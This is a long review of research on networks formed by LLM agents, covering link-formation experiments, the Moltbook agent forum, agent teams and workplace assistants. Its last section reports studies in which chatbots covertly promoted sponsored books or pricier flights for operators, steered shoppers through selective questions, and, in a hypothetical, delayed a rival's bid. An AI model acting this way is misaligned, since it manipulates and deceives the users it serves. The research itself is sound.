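Under standard preferential attachment, a member's chance of getting a new link is proportional to the number of links it already has. If four candidates have 7, 6, 4 and 2 links, a newcomer forming one link chooses the first 7 times in 19, or about 37% of the time. The models came closer to always choosing the best-connected candidates.

The design limited how large a hub could grow. When a network has 1,500 members and a newcomer sees 50 of them, each member has a 1-in-30 chance of being seen. By this arithmetic, a founding member chosen by every newcomer who saw it would finish with about 220 links. If newcomers could see everyone, it would link to all 1,499 others.

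Mehdizadeh and Hilbert accept that the models may simply have used the only information they had. When newcomers were also given one fact about themselves and each candidate, such as age or political orientation, they weighed similarity against popularity. The networks split most sharply by politics and religion.

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026), an audit of 576 simulations that use AI models to imitate human groups, objects to showing agents these counts. People seldom know how many friends a stranger has, except on platforms that display the number, and a list of friend counts also hints at the theory under test. Six recent models asked to guess each simulation's purpose from its instructions were right 65% of the time.

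The audit's team repeated an experiment by De Marzo, Pietronero and Garcia (2023) with the link counts hidden, using 300 agents with individual personalities. Each newcomer talked with every member, formed a one-sentence impression of each, and used these impressions to choose up to three friends. A few agents still collected far more links than the rest. In the upper range, the share of agents above a given number of links fell by roughly half each time that number doubled, whether or not agents could see the counts. The two versions did not differ significantly, although five runs are too few to rule out a sizeable difference. Other effects the team re-tested were much more fragile. For example, the share of simulations that ended in a "balanced" pattern of friends and enemies fell from 61% to 34% when agents had to work out the relationships for themselves.

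Hubs still formed when the counts were hidden, but the likely explanation is different. Newcomers could no longer copy earlier choices directly, so perhaps they kept choosing the same agents because they all liked the same personalities. Early arrivals also had an advantage, since every later newcomer considered them. Names alone may also be enough to produce hubs. In the original experiment, hubs formed even when agents knew only each other's names, and models tend to favour some names over others.

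The objection matters less for AI agents than for simulated people. *The PIMMUR Principles* excludes studies of how groups of AI agents behave in their own right. A real directory of agents might well show how many customers each one has, in which case an experiment that shows these counts would be more realistic than one that hides them.

### Similarity and shared contacts

Popularity matters less when agents know more about the candidates. Papachristou and Yuan (2025), in *Network formation and dynamics among multi-LLMs*, used real data on friendships at three colleges, phone calls in Andorra and contacts within a company. They removed one of a person's contacts and asked a model, acting as that person, to choose a new one from a list that included the missing contact. They then estimated how much each feature of a candidate counted, assuming that the chance of choosing candidate $j$ is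 proportional to

$$d_j^{\,\theta_{PA}}\;w_j^{\,\theta_H}\;c_j^{\,\theta_{TC}}$$

where $d_j$ is the candidate's number of links, $w_j$ its similarity to the person choosing and $c_j$ the number of contacts they share. If $\theta_{PA}$ were 1 and the other exponents 0, this would be textbook preferential attachment.

In the Swarthmore College data, $\theta_{PA}$ was 0.19 for GPT-3.5 and 0.39 for Llama 3 70B, so a candidate with ten times as many links was only about 1.5 or 2.5 times as likely to be chosen, other things being equal. Similarity had a much larger effect. In the Caltech data, $\theta_H$ ranged from 0.65 for GPT-3.5 to 2.43 for Llama 3 70B, so doubling a candidate's similarity score made it between 1.6 and 5.4 times as likely to be chosen. In the company data, by contrast, models in the role of subordinates chose managers over people like themselves.

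Agents that prefer similar partners tend to form close-knit groups rather than a hub, as do agents that prefer AI partners in general. This leaves gaps between groups that a broker can bridge. A preference for partners with shared contacts can have the same effect. In another test, Papachristou and Yuan started with two groups of 25 that had many links inside each group and few between them. The models placed more than half of their new links inside a group, compared with about 35% expected by chance. These links help members bypass a broker within their own group but don't connect the two groups.

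Papachristou and Yuan also compared five models with people. About 100 participants imagined they were students looking for friends, and about 100 others imagined they were employees making professional contacts. Each participant chose one of three profiles, and the models answered the same questions. People and models ranked similarity, popularity and shared contacts in the same order of importance, but a model's answers were much more consistent with each other than people's were.

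That consistency could make hubs larger. If 60 of 100 people choose the better-connected of two candidates, that candidate gets 60 links. The same candidate would get almost 100 links from 100 agents running on one model if they nearly always choose the better-connected candidate.

### Agents that have to persuade each other

In the experiments with lists, candidates had no say in who linked to them. In *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs* (Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026), agents instead pitched to each other. For one kind of task, the researchers cut a passage from a book into five pieces and gave each agent one, so most agents needed others to answer a question about the passage. In the other, agents debated questions such as whether language apps can make someone fluent.

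Each network had two types of agent, R and B, which differed in their AI model, their assigned role or both. The network began with two unconnected agents of each type. A program called the administrator then ran 100 steps, choosing one of three events at random at each one.

| Event | Chance | Who pitches | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new agent looks for contacts | 25% | The new agent | Existing agents |
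| Existing agents approach a new agent | 25% | Existing agents | The new agent |
| Existing agents approach each other | 50% | Existing agents | Existing agents |

The paper's abstract describes a testbed of 100 agents. But half of the steps add no agents, so a run with the default settings should end with about 54.

Each step involved three pitches. In each pitch, the sender wrote a paragraph to persuade the receiver to work with it. The receiver saw this paragraph and the sender's piece of text, role and AI model name. It could refuse, or accept and choose how much text to exchange, how many further rounds to hold and how much reasoning effort to use. These three amounts became the weight of the link.

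The administrator then rescaled the weights so that every step added one unit of each kind of communication. The agents decided how to divide that unit but not how much they communicated in total. For example, when a new agent made all three pitches, it got a full unit of outgoing communication even if the receivers were barely interested.

Zhang and Krishnamurthy measure a type's influence by dividing its outgoing communication by its incoming communication. If type R sends 60% of all communication and receives 50%, it scores 1.2 and type B scores 0.8. A score above 1 means others listen to agents of that type more than those agents listen to others. An influential agent in this experiment isn't necessarily a broker.

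### What the sampling rule adds

The administrator did not give both types an equal chance of taking part. It picked a receiver of type R with probability

$$\pi_R=\frac{D_R+\delta N_R}{D+\delta N}$$

where $D_R$ is all the communication that type R has received so far, $N_R$ is the number of type R agents, and $D$ and $N$ are the totals for both types. A matching rule picked senders according to what each type had already sent. The constant $\delta$, set at 1.5, gives types with little past communication some chance. After 100 steps, $D$ is 300 and $\delta N$ is about 81, so past communication counts almost four times as much as the number of agents.

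The program therefore builds in some preferential attachment before any agent makes a choice. Zhang and Krishnamurthy acknowledge that the resulting hierarchy reflects both this rule and the agents' decisions. They defend the rule by arguing that real agents could not consider everyone, but they report no comparison in which both types were equally likely to be picked.

A rough calculation with the paper's default settings can separate the effect of the agents' preference from that of the sampling rule. If receivers treat both types alike, each type ends up sending 50% of all communication, so the rule creates no lasting gap by itself. If receivers give type R one and a half times as much weight as type B, type R would send about 55% in the long run when both types have equal chances of being picked, and about 62% under the paper's rule. The sampling rule therefore more than doubles the gap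 created by the agents' preference.

The rule doesn't favour popular agents. The administrator chooses a type, then picks an agent of that type at random, and receivers don't see how many links the sender has. So the experiment shows how a favoured type gains links, but not how one agent's popularity attracts more links to it. A few agents did become highly connected, which Zhang and Krishnamurthy contrast with a standard random network. But every node in a standard random network is present from the start, whereas the oldest agents in a growing network have had more time to collect links, whether or not anyone prefers them.

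The college and company data partly make up for the missing comparison. Papachristou and Yuan drew some lists of candidates at random and took others from a recommendation system that favoured likely contacts. The models' preferences stayed in much the same order either way, but the recommendation system strengthened the top one, which was similarity in the college data and popularity in the company data. This also suggests that agents have preferences of their own, and that whoever decides which candidates they see can magnify those preferences.

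### Where the shares settle

Zhang and Krishnamurthy also use a mean-field model, which follows each type's average share of communication instead of individual agents. In simplified form, a type's share changes as follows:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t+\frac{1}{t+1}\left(\Delta_{t+1}-\theta_t\right)$$

Here $\theta_t$ is the type's share of all communication so far and $\Delta_{t+1}$ is its share in the next step. If a type has 50% after nine steps and gets 80% of the tenth, its share rises to 53%. The same result in the hundredth step would raise it from 50% to only 50.3%. The share stops drifting when the type gets the same share of new communication, on average, as it already has.

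The paper proves that each type's share always settles at the same point, as long as new shares don't respond too strongly to existing ones. A type that gets ahead by chance should therefore lose its lead unless agents actually prefer it. The process is less winner-takes-all than the term "preferential attachment" may suggest.

However, the proof may not cover the experiments. According to the appendix, the shares are guaranteed to have a single settling point if a certain quantity is below 1, but with the default settings that quantity is at least 1.6. The shares can still settle without the guarantee, as they do in the rough calculation. In tests on two pairs of models, the mean-field predictions differed from the simulated shares by about 10% and 11% on average.

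### Better models or better job titles

When paired models differed mainly in size or version, the stronger one usually gained more influence. GPT-4.1 gained more than GPT-4.1 mini, Gemini 3.5 Flash more than Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and Llama 3.3 70B more than Llama 3.1 8B. The gap varied with the task. Proprietary models from the GPT, Gemini and Grok families also generally gained more influence than the open Llama, Qwen and Mistral models they were paired with.

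The receivers could see the name of the sender's model, so they may have relied on its reputation rather than recognised better work. Hiding the name would be an easy way to test this.

An agent's role could affect its influence more than its model did. When all agents ran on Gemini 3.5 Flash, Explainers generally gained more influence than Verifiers, Proponents more than Opponents in debates, and Comprehensive Analysts more than Selective Analysts. Zhang and Krishnamurthy found the same pattern with a GPT model. They then gave the less influential roles to Gemini 3.5 Flash and the more influential ones to the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and the weaker model still typically gained more influence. They call this a glass-ceiling effect, in which agents stay on the margins despite being at least as capable as the central ones.

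The receivers' instructions probably contributed to this, because they told receivers to favour the more reliable agent but to judge it by the "persuasiveness, representativeness, and confidence of its pitch". An agent whose job is to explain can easily say what it offers, and may sound more appealing than one whose job is to find faults. Receivers could also see each agent's role. An operator could exploit this by changing an agent's job title and style without making it any better at the task.

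### What happens to the answers

To test whether central agents spread their mistakes, Zhang and Krishnamurthy froze the links in the finished networks and let the agents communicate for five more rounds on each of 50 questions. When the more reliable agents were central, the share of agents with correct answers rose and the share making false claims fell. The opposite happened when the less reliable agents were central.

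They then weakened links from the favoured type to the other type, for example from Explainers to Verifiers, by subtracting a fixed amount from each link's weight. In networks that favoured less reliable agents, this modestly improved accuracy on the book questions and improved the quality of the debate answers. In networks that favoured more reliable agents, it made both worse.

According to the paper's abstract, strengthening preferential attachment helps when stronger agents are central. But the test only weakened links, so the benefit of strengthening them is inferred from the harm done by weakening them. The subtraction also targets one type's links to the other, rather than a general tendency to favour agents that are already prominent. Using it well would require knowing beforehand which type was less reliable. Every agent in this test ran on Gemini 3.5 Flash, so the result doesn't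 directly show what happens when a weaker model dominates a stronger one.

### Teams with a job to finish

Hubs did not form in a large experiment where agents had a shared job and could contact any teammate directly. *When Agents Coordinate* (Destefanis and Aste, 2026) reports 1,902 runs in which copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 worked on programming tasks. In one task, different agents held different parts of a specification. In the others, each agent was responsible for one or more steps in a chain.

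If every agent contacts every other, the number of messages grows roughly with the square of the team's size. Growth was close to this in teams of up to eight. On a four-step chain, messages grew with team size to the power of 1.92. On the shared specification, the power was 1.76 in one set of runs and 2.44 in another with identical instructions, so a single set of runs can be unreliable.

| Agents | Messages per run, shared specification | Messages per run, 16-step chain |
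|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.1 | not tested |
| 4 | 28.5 | 21.4 |
| 8 | 71.3 | 47.0 |
| 16 | not tested | 46.8 |

Much of the early growth came from agents making first contact with each other. On the shared specification, an agent sent each teammate an average of about three messages in teams of two, but 1.27 in teams of eight. On the 16-step chain, the total number of messages stopped growing between eight and sixteen agents because the agents began to address the whole team at once. Messages to a single teammate fell from 34.6 to 12.2 per run, while messages to everyone rose from 12.3 to 34.0. An agent can't gain much by passing on information that the whole team received at the same time.

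The task determined which agents stayed in touch. In teams of eight working on the shared specification, the average agent had repeated contact with 5.5 of its seven teammates, and those teammates were mostly in contact with each other. On the four-step chain, the average was about three teammates. Neither network had a clear centre.

The agents that sent the most messages weren't necessarily the most important. In teams of eight working on the shared specification, the four agents that held no part of it sent 62% of the messages, because they had to ask their teammates for everything.

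In some runs, Destefanis and Aste told one agent that it was the coordinator, but no hub formed. Only that agent's instructions mentioned the role, so its teammates had no particular reason to report to it. The researchers looked for hubs by searching for channels that carried an unusually large share of an agent's messages. In teams of eight, they found none among 1,170 channels on the shared specification and two among 1,077 on the chain.

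This test could miss a moderate hub. For an agent with seven partners, the standard form of the test flags a channel only if it carries at least about 39% of that agent's messages. A coordinator that received a quarter of every other agent's messages, instead of the seventh expected under an even split, could go undetected. Still, a broker would have had little power in the teams on the shared specification, because most agents were already in direct contact.

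Communication centred on a lead agent in another coding experiment, *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026). Each team's lead received the results of the other agents' work, but every agent could again message any other. Under one set of instructions, 84% of the messages in teams that ran on Sol, the strongest of three models, went from workers to the lead. If messages were spread evenly in a team with three workers, only 25% would go from workers to the lead.

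Agents sent most of their messages to a lead that collected their results, but a coordinator's title alone gave teammates no reason to write to it. Workers sent the lead findings, proposed ways to fit their parts together, reported failed checks and asked questions. Leads running on stronger models also wrote to their workers more often, from 0.15 messages per task with the weakest model to 2 with the strongest.

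The workers could contact each other without going through the lead. They sent each other less than one message per task, even when their instructions told them to collaborate.

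## What happens in live networks when automated agents join?

Live networks show what agents do outside the laboratory, but it is harder to work out why they do it. In the experiments on link choice, researchers decided which candidates each agent saw. Nobody does that on a public website, where operators start and stop agents as they please and many agents leave within minutes. On one forum, an agent commented on posts by 3,473 others in under two weeks, far more contacts than a person could maintain. Hardly any agents there commented back to those who commented on their posts.

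### Bots among people

*People Are Strange When You're a Stranger* (Aiello, Deplano and colleagues, 2012) describes an early test on aNobii, a social network for book lovers. The researchers ran a bot with an empty profile that at first only visited other members' pages. Members could see who had visited them, and many wrote to the bot, which became widely known on the site. When it later began recommending members to each other, some formed the links it suggested.

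For a while, then, a high contact rate alone gave the bot some influence over who met whom. But the members it introduced no longer needed it and could have found each other without it. It was also famous partly because it was mysterious, and an unexplained visitor would probably attract less interest today.

In *Bots Are Less Central Than Verified Accounts during Contentious Political Events*, González-Bailón and De Domenico (2021) studied social media during the 2017 Catalan referendum and the yellow-vest protests in France. Bots attracted more attention than ordinary human accounts but significantly less than verified ones, which at the time belonged mostly to news outlets, politicians and other public figures. The study used software to guess which accounts were bots, so some accounts may be misclassified.

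An account can control how many messages it sends, but not how many people answer them or pass them on. Suppose a bot comments once on a post by each of 1,000 people who have no other links, and nobody replies. If a map of the network ignores the direction of the comments, the bot is the centre of a star and has a betweenness of 499,500, one for each pair of people it connects. If the map includes direction, the bot's betweenness is zero, because every link leads away from it and no path can run through it. The bot could still carry news from one person's post to another person, but only if the second person reads its comments, and without replies there is no evidence that anyone does.

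### Three maps of Moltbook

The same problem affects most of what researchers know about Moltbook, a forum for AI agents that opened in late January 2026. It works like Reddit, with agents posting, commenting and voting in topic-based communities, but people can only watch. The agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that operators install on their own machines.

*Let There Be Claws* mapped who contacted whom during the first twelve days. *Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations* (Yee and Koh, 2026) used an archive of roughly the first three weeks. *Emergence of Fragility in LLM-Based Social Networks* (Sodano, Sciangula and colleagues, 2026) used its own data, collected from the site.

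| | *Let There Be Claws* | Yee and Koh | Sodano and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 15,083 | 90,704 | 39,924 |
| What counts as a link | A comment on another agent's post | A reply or mention | A comment on another agent's post |
| Most central group | No figure | 77 agents (0.08%) | 343 agents (0.9%) |
| Agents active in many communities | One commented in 250; 63% of commenters stayed in one | 91 agents (0.1%) | No figure |

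The two figures for the central group differ mainly because they measure different things. Sodano and colleagues looked for the most tightly connected set of agents and found 343, each linked to at least 102 of the others. Yee and Koh had a program sort agents into groups by their number of links, betweenness and other features of their position. It put 93.5% of them into a single inactive group. The 77 are the agents Yee and Koh call hubs and super-connectors.

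Each member of the tightly connected core has at least 102 links, so information has many ways around any one of them. In Goyal and Vega-Redondo's model, no member could therefore act as a broker and charge for connecting two others in the core. An agent outside the core might still depend on a single member, but a count of the core's members doesn't show how many outside agents do.

The agents that were active in many communities look more like brokers, and *Let There Be Claws* describes them as occupying structural holes, or gaps between groups. But in the same data, about 70% of comment links ran between groups identified by a clustering program. If direct links between groups are that common, few agents need a broker to reach another group.

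The paper's betweenness ranking is even weaker evidence. It comes from a second network, which links two agents if they posted in the same community, so an agent could rank first without ever exchanging a word with another. This rule produced about 32 million links among 10,191 agents, mostly because of one large general community, and the analysis kept the heaviest ones.

The maps also miss some of the comments on the busiest posts. *Let There Be Claws* could collect at most 100 comments per post. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, later found that posts with more than 100 comments made up only 0.49% of posts but attracted about 62% of all comments. The most popular authors therefore probably had many more links than the early map shows.

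### Removing the hubs

Sodano and colleagues tested how much the network depended on its hubs by deleting agents from the map and measuring how much of the largest connected part remained.

| Agents removed | Left after random removal | Left after removing those with the most commenters | Left after removing those who commented on the most agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 98% | 75% |
| 5% | 94% | 73% | 59% |
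| 10% | 86% | 64% | 45% |
| 20% | 78% | 49% | 15% |

Removing about 400 agents, the 1% of commenters who commented to the most other agents, cut off another 24% of the network. Removing the 1% who received comments from the most agents did almost no damage. Sodano and colleagues conclude that agents who start many interactions hold the network together by connecting its parts.

The test, however, treated every comment as a two-way link, whether or not anyone answered it. The median user had written one comment, while the most active had written 120,969. Many quiet agents were probably connected to the network only because a mass commenter had once commented on one of their posts. Removing that commenter disconnects them, but they may not have lost anything they used. Even before any hub was removed, 99.9% of agents were in one connected network when direction was ignored, but only 33.5% were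 in the largest group whose members could all reach each other by following comments in one direction.

The effect of deleting 400 agents at once is also weak evidence of how much power any one of them had. Half of the agents belonged to a set in which every member had at least seven links to other members, so losing a single hub would not have isolated them. The result would matter more if one operator ran all 400.

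### Were the comments communication?

Comments on Moltbook rarely led to two-way exchanges. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) covers 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from the first 40 days. In 91.4% of the threads that had comments, the agent that wrote the post never commented. Reciprocity, the share of links that have a matching link in the other direction, was 3.3%. The paper compares this with 22% for followers on Twitter and 30% to 60% in other human communities. *Let There Be Claws* found about 1%. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026), which also counted replies to comments as links, found low reciprocity too.

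When a post got a comment, the first one typically arrived within 55 seconds. This speed alone doesn't show that agents ignored the post, since a language model can read and answer one within seconds. The content of the comments is better evidence. Zerhoudi and colleagues used software trained on human debates to check whether comments supported, disputed or rephrased the post above them, and 64.6% did none of these. Comments also shared very few words with the posts, although a short, relevant reply to a long post would score low on that measure too.

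Most agents did not reply to each other's comments either. In *Interaction Theater* (2026), which covers 3.5 million comments, only 5% replied to another comment, and the rest replied to a post. Zerhoudi and colleagues found no replies to comments in 85.6% of threads, but their crawler missed some nested replies. De Marzo and colleagues had more complete threads, and among discussions with at least 25 comments, they found that only 13.2% were completely flat and the median was three levels deep. Longer discussions were wider but hardly any deeper.

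A broker has to carry information from one place to another, and there is little sign that Moltbook's agents did. In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) compared what agents posted before and after they commented on someone else's post. On average, the agents' posts did not become more similar to the post they had commented on, and the pattern looked much the same for randomly chosen posts from the same day. Agents may still have privately told their operators what they read, which would leave no trace on the forum.

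Yee and Koh looked for agents solving technical problems together. Of 60,045 technical threads, only 164 involved at least three agents, five comments and half an hour of discussion. Those threads scored worse than similar single-agent threads on a scale that rewarded working code and tests. Yee and Koh acknowledge that problems attracting several agents may be harder.

Agents can communicate, since teams of them with a shared programming job wrote to each other constantly. But most agents on Moltbook had nothing to gain from an exchange. In a market where agents hire each other, a reply would be worth money, and the same agents might behave very differently.

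### Did the hubs last?

Two findings about the hubs seem to conflict. *Topological collapse of higher-order interactions bottlenecks collective intelligence in AI agent societies* (Lu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) measured how unequally agents shared the forum's links over eight weeks. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all agents have the same number of links and close to 1 if one agent has nearly all of them, stayed above 0.59 every week. But Li, Li and Zhou ranked the agents each day and found that the ones at the top kept changing.

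The ranking used PageRank, which gives an agent a high score if it receives attention from others who themselves receive a lot. Only a handful of agents stood out each day. The top few agents' share of influence fell sharply after the first days and stayed low.

The findings are compatible, because a network can remain unequal while its most central agents keep changing. The second finding matters more for lasting power, since an agent that is central for only a couple of days can't do much with its position. That study dates from February, though, so it can't show whether a stable group of hubs formed later. In an interview with AIhub, *Emergence of fragility in LLM-based social networks* (2026), Francesco Bertolotti, one of the researchers who tested the removal of hubs, also treated whether the pattern would last as an open question.

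Arriving early seemed to help. *Let There Be Claws* reports that the first quarter of agents to post received a median of 21 upvotes, compared with 1 for the last quarter. But the early agents had more days to collect votes, and the paper doesn't correct for that. Votes may also be a poor guide to influence here. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that karma, the forum's reputation score, was almost uncorrelated with an agent's activity. The agent with the most karma, about 235,000 points, had written four posts.

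Few agents stayed long enough to build a position in the network. In the first twelve days, the median time between an account's first and last recorded action was about two and a half minutes. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 92.7% of agents that had posted or commented at least five times had stopped at least two days before the 40-day period ended.

Meta agreed to buy the forum in March 2026, and the forum's team was to join Meta's Superintelligence Labs, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents* (2026). De Marzo and colleagues were still collecting data on 6 October, when agents were writing roughly 10,000 posts and tens of thousands of comments a day. But the number of weekly active agents had fallen by more than 90% from its peak of nearly 124,000.

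### The people behind the agents

Each account appears on these maps as a separate agent, but far fewer people ran them. De Marzo and colleagues cite an investigation by the security firm Wiz, which found that about 17,000 people controlled the 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each. Most of those accounts never posted.

A map of accounts can miss a broker who runs many of them. Suppose one operator runs 88 agents and keeps each in a different community. No agent connects two communities, so the map would show no broker, even though the operator can read what the agents see in all 88. To detect the operator's role, researchers would have to group accounts by operator, and the forum's public data don't allow that.

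Some operators acted on a large scale. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) found that four accounts wrote 32% of all comments in the first two weeks, often within a second of each other. Their share fell to 0.5% after the forum intervened. Lu and colleagues found at least one sign of coordination, such as duplicated text or synchronised posting, in 66.1% of agents. Excluding those agents reduced the Gini coefficient for links only from 0.86 to 0.78, so coordinated accounts do not explain most of the inequality in links.

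It is less clear how often people told agents what to post. OpenClaw wakes an agent at regular intervals, so Li reasoned that regular posting suggests an agent acting on its own and irregular posting suggests a person stepping in. Li classed 15.3% of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts as autonomous and 54.8% as human-influenced, with the rest in between.

A security breach gave Li a natural experiment to check this against. The forum went offline for 44 hours, and operators then had to log their agents back in by hand. Agents with irregular timing came back first, as expected if their operators were paying attention. But scripts can also produce irregular timing. Of the 100 most active agents that Zerhoudi and colleagues examined, 99 had irregular timing, yet they worked in bursts faster than a person could type. The 54.8% is therefore a doubtful estimate of the share of agents that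 people steered.

The forum's owners also steered the agents, probably more than most operators did. By default, agents fetched a checklist from Moltbook's server every 30 minutes and carried out its steps. Another file included the instruction to "be the friend who shows up". Zerhoudi and colleagues used archived copies of these files to see what happened when the instructions changed. Agents responded at once to new limits on how often they could post. They ignored general advice, such as to upvote good posts, until it became a step on the checklist. The number of daily posts halved after the checklist was redesigned on 1 March.

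Much of the agents' apparent social behaviour may therefore come from one company's checklist. In it, the company told agents to look at the feed and perhaps comment, and they commented in huge numbers. A different checklist could have produced more replies or sent most agents to the same few accounts.

### When both sides have to agree

An agent can comment on Moltbook without anyone's consent. On Pilot Protocol, a network that lets agents send each other encrypted messages, both agents must accept a link before they can communicate. *Emergent Social Structures in Autonomous AI Agent Networks* (Calin, 2026) mapped these links among 626 agents on a single day in February 2026.

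The network had a few well-connected agents, but none was close to being a single centre. Agents had 6.29 links on average and 39 at most, so even the largest hub was linked to only about 6% of the others. Links that 401 agents had formed with themselves inflate the average, which is 5.01 without them. The largest connected group contained 412 agents, and 66 had no link with anyone else.

An agent's contacts were often linked to each other. On average, 37% of the possible pairs among them were linked (a clustering coefficient of 0.37), about 47 times the share expected in a random network of the same size and density. Calin did not report betweenness, which measures how often an agent lies on the shortest paths between others, so the map doesn't show whether any hubs connected these close-knit groups. Calin suggests that the largest hub might be a broker or coordinator because it listed no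 skills, but 42% of all agents listed none.

Five links per agent is far below the 150 or more relationships a person can maintain, so communication capacity evidently did not limit these agents. They may have had no reason to form more links, or the network may have been too new.

Calin says that most of the agents found and joined the network by themselves and chose whom to trust. This is hard to verify because Calin's company runs the network and the data don't distinguish these agents from the ones that people installed by hand. Calin suggests that automated set-up scripts may explain the links agents formed with themselves. Scripts could also explain why many links join agents that registered one after another. The data also don't show whether linked agents ever used their links.

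### Assistants at work

Operators gain more from a broker's position in a workplace than on a forum, but the typical workplace AI assistant works for one person and doesn't contact anyone on its own. It could still change human networks by saving people time or by answering questions they would otherwise have asked a colleague.

*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the largest trials, which followed 7,137 office workers at 66 firms for six months. Randomly selected workers received Microsoft's Copilot, an assistant built into the programs they already used for email, documents and meetings. In the second half of the trial, those who used it spent about two hours less on email each week and worked less outside normal hours.

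The researchers detected no change in the number or mix of tasks that people did, and an earlier version of the study found no significant change in time spent in meetings. They suggested that workers had mainly changed what they could change alone, such as answering email faster, whereas cancelling a weekly meeting needs everyone's agreement. The same reasoning might apply to new working relationships, which also depend on more than one person.

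Workers who spend two hours less on email may be writing to the same people more quickly, or may have stopped writing to some of them. They could use the time saved for contacts in other departments, as might happen if time were the main limit on brokers, or to finish the day's work earlier. We can't tell which of these happened from hours spent on email alone. The trial also gave the assistant to some workers and not to their colleagues, so its results may be a poor guide to a firm where everyone has one.

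An experiment at the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble suggests how an AI assistant could replace a colleague. In *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2025), 776 professionals developed product ideas, either alone or in pairs of one technical and one commercial specialist. People working alone without AI tended to stay within their own field, but both kinds of specialist made more balanced proposals when they used AI. Individuals with AI also did about as well as pairs without it.

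If that held in daily work, a technical specialist might no longer need a contact in the commercial department, or a broker who knows someone there. Brokers who mainly pass on general know-how would lose some of their value, but those who pass on news that isn't written down would not. But the experiment lasted only a day and the researchers formed the pairs, so it can't show whether people went on to consult different colleagues.

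To find out, researchers would need to map one organisation's network before high-capacity agents arrive and again after people have used them long enough to change their habits. The maps would have to show who turns to whom, who connects groups that have no other link, and which messages an agent wrote and for whom. Moltbook can't provide these maps because it had no human network to begin with, and the workplace trials measured hours and output instead. Without both maps, researchers can't tell whether an agent has taken over a position between groups that a person used to hold.

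## What can an AI intermediary do with its position, and who controls it?

A participant can be central to a network without having any power. On Moltbook, some agents commented on thousands of posts and appeared at the centre of the network map, but few agents answered them. An intermediary has brokerage power only if it can select, delay, alter or charge for what passes between two parties, and those parties cannot easily go elsewhere.

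A postal service that must deliver every sealed letter at a fixed price has little power over two towns, even if it is the only route between them. An interpreter could misquote both sides, but also has little power if each side can easily call another interpreter.

### Choosing what gets through

People who search a shop's website can scroll past the advertisements. Candelon, Andres and Manchon (2026) point out in *AI agents are deciding who captures the value* that people who send an agent instead get a short list and never see what it left out.

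In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) measured how far an operator could steer such choices. They randomly marked a fifth of the e-books in a real catalogue as sponsored, then had 2,012 regular readers each pick one book from the catalogue. They also asked the readers which books the system had promoted and scored each reader by the share of correct answers, giving zero to those who noticed no promotion.

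| How readers looked for a book | Chose a sponsored book | Average score for spotting promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine that ranked sponsored books higher | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to promote sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| The same, without labels and told to hide its aim | 40.7% | 9.5% |

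Putting sponsored books first had little effect. Most of the steering came from what the chatbot said about them, and labels did not significantly reduce it. The experiment shows influence more clearly than harm. The sponsored books were chosen at random, so they were no worse on average than the others, and readers who had been steered were about as likely as the rest to keep their book when offered a dollar instead.

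*Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports tests in which harm is easier to see. After gentle prompting by the operator, most of 23 leading models recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much. Of four short prompts that users could add to protect themselves, the best cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on average across ten open-source models and eliminated them in two OpenAI models. Users can therefore avoid the intermediary's influence with a single sentence, but only if they suspect they need it. In the e-book experiment, only 22% of readers noticed any bias when the chatbot openly promoted books without a label.

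An operator can also steer people before the agent recommends anything. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) describes a platform whose agent asks about whatever the platform's favoured product does best. For example, a laptop seller's agent might ask how much battery life you need but never ask about weight. You answer honestly, and the agent recommends the laptop that best fits your answer. An auditor who checked only the final ranking would find nothing wrong. The paper tests this with synthetic shoppers, so it doesn't show how often real platforms do it.

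### Holding a message back

A request can fail because of delay, even if no one refuses it. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) gave each member of a group their own agent and had the agents arrange a shared meal or trip. One user made a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish. The agent that placed the order had been sent the request in at least 94% of completed orders and bookings. But the request had reached the text that agent was working from by the time it placed the order in only 47% to 67% of them.

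Agents that had the request in front of them honoured it 56% to 68% of the time, compared with 19% to 36% for those that didn't. To test whether timing caused the failures, the researchers re-ran failed cases and made the ordering agent read its messages before it could check out. With Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, 73% of these re-runs honoured the request, compared with 46% of re-runs without the change. With the smaller Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 62% and 30%.

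An operator with a motive could delay messages on purpose, which nobody did in that experiment. Suppose a factory collects bids through an agent whose operator also owns one of the suppliers. A rival's cheaper bid arrives at four o'clock, and the agent forwards it at six, an hour after the deadline. The agent's records would show that it had delivered every bid. The rival could protect itself by sending a copy directly to the factory, if it knew whom to send it to.

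### Changing the message

In one well-documented case, human intermediaries replaced what they were supposed to pass on. *In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King* (Waardenburg, Huysman and Sergeeva, 2022) reports on 31 months of fieldwork with the Dutch police, who had introduced an algorithm to predict where and when crimes would happen. Intelligence officers had to explain its predictions to police managers. Before that, they had mostly searched databases for other officers, a low-status job.

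At first the intelligence officers copied out every prediction, but the managers found the lists too long to use. The officers asked the data scientists why the system flagged particular places, but the answers did not explain individual predictions. So the officers cut about 28 predicted time slots to five and about 56 locations to two, and added their own explanations from police files. Eventually they set the algorithm aside and gave the managers recommendations based on their own analysis.

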